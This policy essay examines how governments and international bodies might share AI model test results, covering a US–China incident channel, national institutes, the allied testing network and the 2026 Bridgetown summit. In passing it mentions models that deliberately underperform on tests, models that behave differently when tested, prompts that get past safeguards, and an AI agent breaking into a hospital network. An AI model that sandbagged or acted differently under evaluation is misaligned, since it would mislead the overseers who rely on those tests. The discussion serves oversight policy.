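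During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), agrees with the White House's on the substance, although only the White House calls it a dialogue on "super intelligence". Neither account includes a promise of access to a model.

Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what one side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, the public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

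Specialists who spoke to VOA expected the channel to carry notices of incidents, not technology. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents before it could notify the other. The United States took a step towards that on 9 October, when Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

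Even an incident notice can contain secrets. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, a useful first warning would include when it happened, which internet addresses the attack came from, and whether the company had stopped it. None of that would reveal how the company trained the agent. But the hospital's engineers would then want to know how the agent got in, and the answer might describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet. If American hospitals use the same software, telling China about the flaw would also show it how to attack them. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that how long it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

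Bessent wanted the dialogue to cover more than emergencies. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the United States and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences.

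Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. The main result on AI was an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it. Bessent described this understanding to CNBC on 20 November, but no written statement from the talks contains it. His account, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, also covered American limits on chip sales to China but not the exchange of testing practices. On 16 November, days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department had moved to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power on advanced American chips in other countries.

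In 1999, spying allegations ended the exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories. Talks between ministers are easier to continue during a spy scandal because they don't bring foreign scientists near valuable secrets.

The formal November round of the AI dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. The two sides confirmed the round for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but whether it went ahead is unconfirmed. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

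Either government could permit an exchange of testing practices much more easily than a visit from the other side's testers. American and Chinese specialists could compare how they recruit novices for a trial, set a pass mark, or check whether a model is deliberately underperforming, without showing each other a model or even a score. They would only need to withhold prompts that get past safeguards. Using the same methods would let the two countries make sense of each other's results if they ever agreed to share them.

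## Must deep access stay with national bodies?

Comparing test methods doesn't settle who should run the tests. Suppose an American developer has an unreleased model that scores 75% on the written biology test described earlier, well above the pass mark of 60%. At least one government ought to know the score before release, and others would want to. There are five main ways to decide who learns it and in how much detail.

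| Arrangement | Who sees what | What a rival state could gain | What other states must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| National institutes only | The American institute tests the model and sees whatever the developer allows | Nothing directly, so it would have to hack the institute or recruit someone there | That the test was sound, and that Washington would tell them about a bad result |
| Sharing among allies | Several allied institutes see the full results, and some may test the model themselves | The same material, through whichever institute has the weakest security | That one ally would speak up if another hid something |
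| US–China exchange | Each government's testers see some of the other's results or models | Whatever the exchange covers, because the rival is the partner | That the two powers report what they find |
| National tests, shared findings | The institute sees everything, and an international panel learns only "above", "below" or "can't tell" | Little beyond the answer | That the institute ran the agreed test honestly on the right model |
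| A panel with an inner circle | A few approved members see the full record, and the rest see their conclusion | Whatever one recruited member can copy or remember | The inner circle's judgement |

### The case for national limits

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, makes the most careful argument for keeping deep access with national bodies. (AISI stands for AI Safety Institute, the name both countries' institutes used at the time.) She proposes asking whether information that might be useful to other institutes could contain a company's private knowledge, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security. If the answer to both questions is no, the two institutes should share the information with the international network of institutes. If either answer is yes, they should keep it or give it only to a trusted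 ally. They should decide unclear cases one by one.

Thurnherr's first group, which she calls "No Brainers", includes lessons on running an institute, standards for testing models, software for running the tests, and a common definition of an AI incident. The middle group includes early research, forecasts of future models' capabilities, detailed test methods, and test results for models already on sale. The last group is roughly what a panel with deep access would want: unreleased models, pre-release test results, weights, training secrets, and detailed reports of break-ins at developers.

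Under her scheme, the American institute might tell London about the 75% score before the developer released the model, but it wouldn't tell the network until afterward. The score would move into the middle group after the release because it would be less useful to a competitor.

She argues that sharing with more recipients leads to more leaks, just as adding members to a panel does. Even a bare result, she adds, can steer a competitor towards research it wouldn't otherwise have considered promising. Her other reason is commercial. Where the law doesn't compel companies to cooperate, they can stop giving an institute access if it shares their secrets too widely, which would leave nobody outside the company able to see anything.

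Thurnherr was writing about a network of friendly governments. If the British and American institutes shouldn't give Canada or Japan an unreleased model by default, they have even less reason to give one to a panel with Chinese and Russian members. In September, American officials took a similar position even towards Britain, though they offered less argument for it.

She calls her framework provisional, and its risk ratings are her own judgement rather than a count of past leaks. She expects its conclusions to change with circumstances. For example, if the institutes gained the power to compel companies to share information, they would have less reason to fear losing the companies' goodwill. She considers only what serves Britain and the United States, so her paper would offer little reassurance to a country with neither a frontier developer nor an institute.

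### What a national institute might not report

A government that tests its own companies has reasons to keep a bad result quiet. Publishing the 75% score could drive away the developer's foreign customers, embarrass officials who had praised the company, and show rivals that the model is worth stealing. The government could withhold the score without lying, either by classifying the result or by saying only that the developer had agreed to improve its safeguards.

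Trust in another country's regulator can fail without a cover-up, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the plane after leaving much of the checking to Boeing, and other countries largely relied on its judgement. After a second crash in March 2019 brought the death toll to 346, China grounded the plane two days before the United States did. Other governments could at least see the wreckage and ground the planes at their own airports, but a government that has never seen a test of an AI model has much less to go on.

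Pouget, Dennis and colleagues warn in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) that national institutes remain subject to domestic interests and political influence. They also expect most countries to have no institute for the foreseeable future. If access stayed purely national, those countries would see only what developers and foreign governments chose to publish.

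### What the allied network has done

Sharing among allies would spread the knowledge a little further, and the governments involved have been working towards it since 2023. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, ten countries, the European Union and leading AI companies agreed that it was important to work together to test the next generation of models for national security and other risks, according to a UK government statement (2023). China had signed the summit's general declaration the day before but wasn't part of this smaller group. In 2024 a similar group signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which mentions sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks.

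The network dates from November 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China isn't a member. Before the network's first meeting, Pouget and colleagues wrote that including China would be crucial if the network were to host a global report on advanced AI. They didn't know whether China would set up an institute or whether the other members would welcome it.

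In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name. The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the network would be called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

The network has run at least three joint tests. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes the first, in which American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024. The experts met weekly and compared choices that can change a score, such as how random and how long the model's answers could be. They also ran the model on two testing platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

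The test required no secret access, because Meta had already published the model's weights and the questions came from public tests of school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. A Chinese laboratory could have run the same test without permission.

The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested AI agents, which can plan a task and use tools to carry it out, on problems including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Both exercises were meant more to improve testing methods than to judge any one model.

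The Australian department doesn't list the United States among the participants in the second exercise, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science doesn't list it for the third. The country with most of the secrets may therefore have missed two of the three exercises. Even if every member had taken part, they would have been practising on problems that don't depend on those secrets.

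The most sensitive work has involved fewer countries. In December 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model, which they had run before its release. This shows that two governments can share deep access, but they were exceptionally close allies, and by September 2026 the American government was asking developers to delay British access.

Chinese scientists object to the whole approach. In April 2026, 16 Chinese scientific societies issued a statement opposing "exclusive 'small circles'" in AI research and governance, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*. China has since set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* presents as a way to help developing countries. The scientists'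 complaint is weaker because China is also preparing to restrict its best models. But the allied network does have a credibility problem. Beijing could call it protectionism if the network declared a Chinese model dangerous, and few people there would be convinced if it cleared an American one.

### What the United States and China could do together

A direct exchange would solve the problem of China's absence by giving the main rival a seat. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks of working with a rival. Joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It could help one rival catch up with the other. It could expose secrets about things other than AI, such as the weak points of a power grid. It could also let a hostile partner do damage, for instance by hiding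 a back door in shared software.

They then consider these risks in four kinds of safety work: verification (checking a claim about a model or a data centre), protocols (written rules and best practices), infrastructure (shared computers and software), and evaluation (measuring what a model can do).

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Exposure of other secrets | Chance to do damage |
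|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely, though some methods could reveal unknown properties of a model | Avoidable if both sides check only claims they already know | Inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and security | A hidden flaw could let a cheat appear to comply |
| Protocols | Unlikely, because they mostly record existing knowledge | Minimal where both sides already know the subject | Avoidable by staying off sensitive topics | None directly, though states may push standards that favour them |
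| Infrastructure | Possible, because safety tools can also speed up other research | Possible, but a shared system makes a rival's progress easier to notice | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, or hidden back doors |
| Evaluation | Unlikely, except that a hard test can become a target for developers | Techniques for getting the best out of a model may transfer | Likely for hacking tests, unlikely for tests of bias | Small for shared questions, larger for joint tests of a model |

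The paper concludes that rivals could start more easily with verification and protocols than with infrastructure and evaluation, but it doesn't say they should avoid the latter two.

Their best example of help for a rival is the four-word instruction "think step by step". Adding it to a prompt significantly improved models' performance on many tasks. An evaluator would use such a trick to find the upper limit of a dangerous ability, but a rival could use it to make a better product.

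By these findings, jointly testing an unreleased model is among the riskiest kinds of evaluation for a panel, because the partners need privileged access to the model and the equipment. Writing a question set together carries little risk, and so does measuring whether models produce false or biased answers. A panel could therefore reduce what it exposes by choosing its subject carefully. Studying whether models behave differently when tested, for example, needs no knowledge of weapons and may expose little until someone looks for the cause inside the model.

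The paper also provides many of the strongest arguments that some international access is feasible. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and the United States had an obvious interest in preventing an accidental Soviet detonation. Bucknall and colleagues also report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and that since 2017 China has been the most common foreign partner in American AI safety papers.

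Sharing published papers or explaining a safety lock is very different from giving access to an unreleased model, but these cases show that rivalry doesn't make every technical exchange reckless. The United States explained part of its nuclear safeguards to the Soviet Union, so rivalry alone doesn't justify a blanket ban on sharing safety knowledge with foreigners. Even Thurnherr seems to accept this. She is one of the paper's 22 authors, and the two papers are compatible, since the work listed there as easiest for rivals overlaps heavily with her "No Brainers".

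Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, is another author, and all the authors list Western institutions. A similar group of Chinese researchers might rank the dangers differently, for example by worrying more about inspectors in data centres. The authors also say they didn't study how much good each kind of cooperation would do, so the easiest areas may not be the most useful.

A two-country exchange would also leave out the other 191 members of the UN. Either country could learn of faults in the other's models and keep quiet to protect the exchange. If American testers found that a Chinese model gave dangerous help with biology, they might raise it privately with Beijing while the model remained on sale in Brazil.

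### Passing findings to a panel

The fourth arrangement aims to give those other countries some information without revealing the secret. Pouget and colleagues describe much of what it would need in a paper that grew out of an expert workshop in July 2024, when the UN panel was still a proposal. They argued that no single body could be fast, scientifically rigorous and politically accepted at once, and recommended splitting the work in two.

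The UN would run a broad process covering AI's benefits as well as its risks, with governments closely involved. The model for this process was the UN's climate panel, where 195 governments approve the summary of each report line by line. Their approval gives the findings political weight, but a full cycle takes five to seven years, and several generations of frontier models could be released and replaced in that time. A separate group of independent scientists would therefore write a narrower report on the most advanced AI at least once a year. Governments could help set its questions but wouldn't control the text.

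Pouget and colleagues considered three hosts for the narrower report. They rated the network of institutes weak on global inclusiveness. The OECD was experienced but had a reputation as a club of rich countries. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was more inclusive but had less secure funding. The UN eventually appointed a panel of scientists who serve as individuals, which is closer to the second report than to the first. The British-backed report continued alongside it.

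Neither proposed report would have involved its own tests. For companies' private data, Pouget and colleagues suggested "trusted intermediaries" that could filter, combine and anonymise sensitive material before publishing it. They thought national institutes were well placed to do this. For the biology test, this would mean that an institute gives the panel only one of the agreed answers, as described earlier.

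The obvious objection is that the institute might change the answer. Agreeing on the test beforehand is one safeguard. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes that the UN panel and regulators together develop a common framework for testing frontier models, including "disclosure thresholds". If governments agreed, for example, that any score above 60% must go to the panel, an institute that withheld such a score would be breaking the agreement rather than using its discretion.

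Another reply is to have a second institute repeat the test, which works much better if both use the same questions. Suppose a model's true score is 68%, but the first institute reports 60% so that it can answer "can't tell". The second institute writes its own 200 questions and gets 68%. With that many questions, two honest institutes could differ by almost 10 points by chance, so the 8-point gap wouldn't show that the first had misreported its result. If both asked the model the same 200 questions ten times each, with the same settings, chance should account for only about 3 points, and the first institute would need to explain the gap.

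But Thurnherr warns that institutes that share too much may all end up with the same method and blind spots. If a shared marking guide wrongly accepts a procedure that would fail in a laboratory, every institute will make the same mistake. A sensible compromise would be one common set of questions to catch dishonesty and a smaller set, written separately by each institute, to catch errors.

The harder problem is choosing the second institute. Britain has the most experience, but China might give no weight to a British check on an American result. Singapore could be more acceptable to both sides, and its institute has already tested a Google model inside an enclave without seeing the weights. Even so, giving a second institute full access adds another place to steal from. An American developer would probably accept that risk from Singapore more readily than from a panel of 40.

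Incident reports offer a later check that doesn't rely on the institutes. If an institute cleared a model that then helped someone make a toxin, other governments would have grounds to question the test. Costa Rica has proposed that countries make their incident reports compatible and take steps towards recognising one another's tests, according to a United Nations transcript. Bucknall and colleagues think a shared definition of an incident would be a good start. But incident reports arrive after the harm, and a government inclined to hide a bad test result could hide an incident too, unless the victims are abroad.

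### A panel with an inner circle

Instead of trusting an institute, a panel could let a few of its members see the evidence themselves. Cutting the number of people who read a secret file from 40 to five would make a leak much less likely, but choosing the five would be difficult.

A panel could require its members to hold security clearances, which governments grant after background checks. But an American developer wouldn't be reassured by a clearance from Beijing, and Washington wouldn't clear a Chinese member. The UN could run its own checks, but it would get most of the useful information about a candidate from governments, including the one that might have recruited him as a spy.

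Choosing the inner circle by nationality is simpler but may be worse. An inner circle of Americans for American models would have only two members. Neither is a biologist, so they would be poorly qualified to judge the biology test, and the other 38 panel members would have to trust two citizens of the country whose company was being examined. An inner circle of Chinese members for Chinese models would have the same problem, and nobody could tell whether the two circles had applied the same standard.

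A mixed group would be more credible. If one American, one Chinese member and three people from elsewhere examined every model, their agreement would carry weight because the American and Chinese members would have opposite reasons to bias the result. But this would give a citizen of the main rival access to every model, which the arrangement was supposed to avoid. Nuclear inspections avoided this problem by using people whose governments already knew the secret, but that option isn't available for AI.

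The UN panel would also have to change how it works, because its members have agreed that all of them can see every draft. Members outside the inner circle might refuse to sign a conclusion they couldn't check. The inner circle could be useful for a narrow follow-up, such as finding out why an institute answered "can't tell", but it would be awkward to rely on for the panel's regular work.

### The Bridgetown call

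Countries without frontier developers have begun asking for more than published research. The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. There, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*).

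The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, asks governments and companies to invest more in developing countries' AI capacity (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). At the closing press conference, Guterres said the call from Bridgetown was for states "to begin discussions" on the framework (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*), which is a less firm timetable than the headline suggested.

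The German newspaper Berliner Zeitung reports that the closing declaration is a political appeal by the hosts, not an agreement. It says it is still unclear who will formally endorse the declaration, and that there is no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that the United States planned to send a senior diplomat and that Chinese experts were due to attend, but attending would not commit either government to the declaration. Without those two governments, independent overseers would have no guaranteed access to most of the important models.

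However, "oversight" needn't mean giving foreigners an unreleased model. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg before the summit that the framework wouldn't impose uniform global regulation. He listed comparable evaluations, common terms, openness about serious incidents and near misses, and stronger national testing. Nearly all of this fits the fourth arrangement, in which national institutes run the tests and other countries receive results they can compare. He also wanted safeguards that outsiders could verify independently, and a second institute or a panel would do that verification.

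Head Topics reports that Gill, citing the World Development Report, also said high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A country with no such team won't soon have an institute that can do its own testing or check someone else's biology test.

Such countries do have some power as customers. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, says the right to switch off any AI system her government buys should be a condition of the purchase. A government could demand an independently repeated test in the same way, without needing a treaty or seeing any secrets itself. No developer would change its plans for Barbados alone. But at the same summit, President Emmanuel Macron argued by video that companies should have to accept the principles of a French-led call on AI security before they get access to markets, and developers would be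 reluctant to lose a European market.
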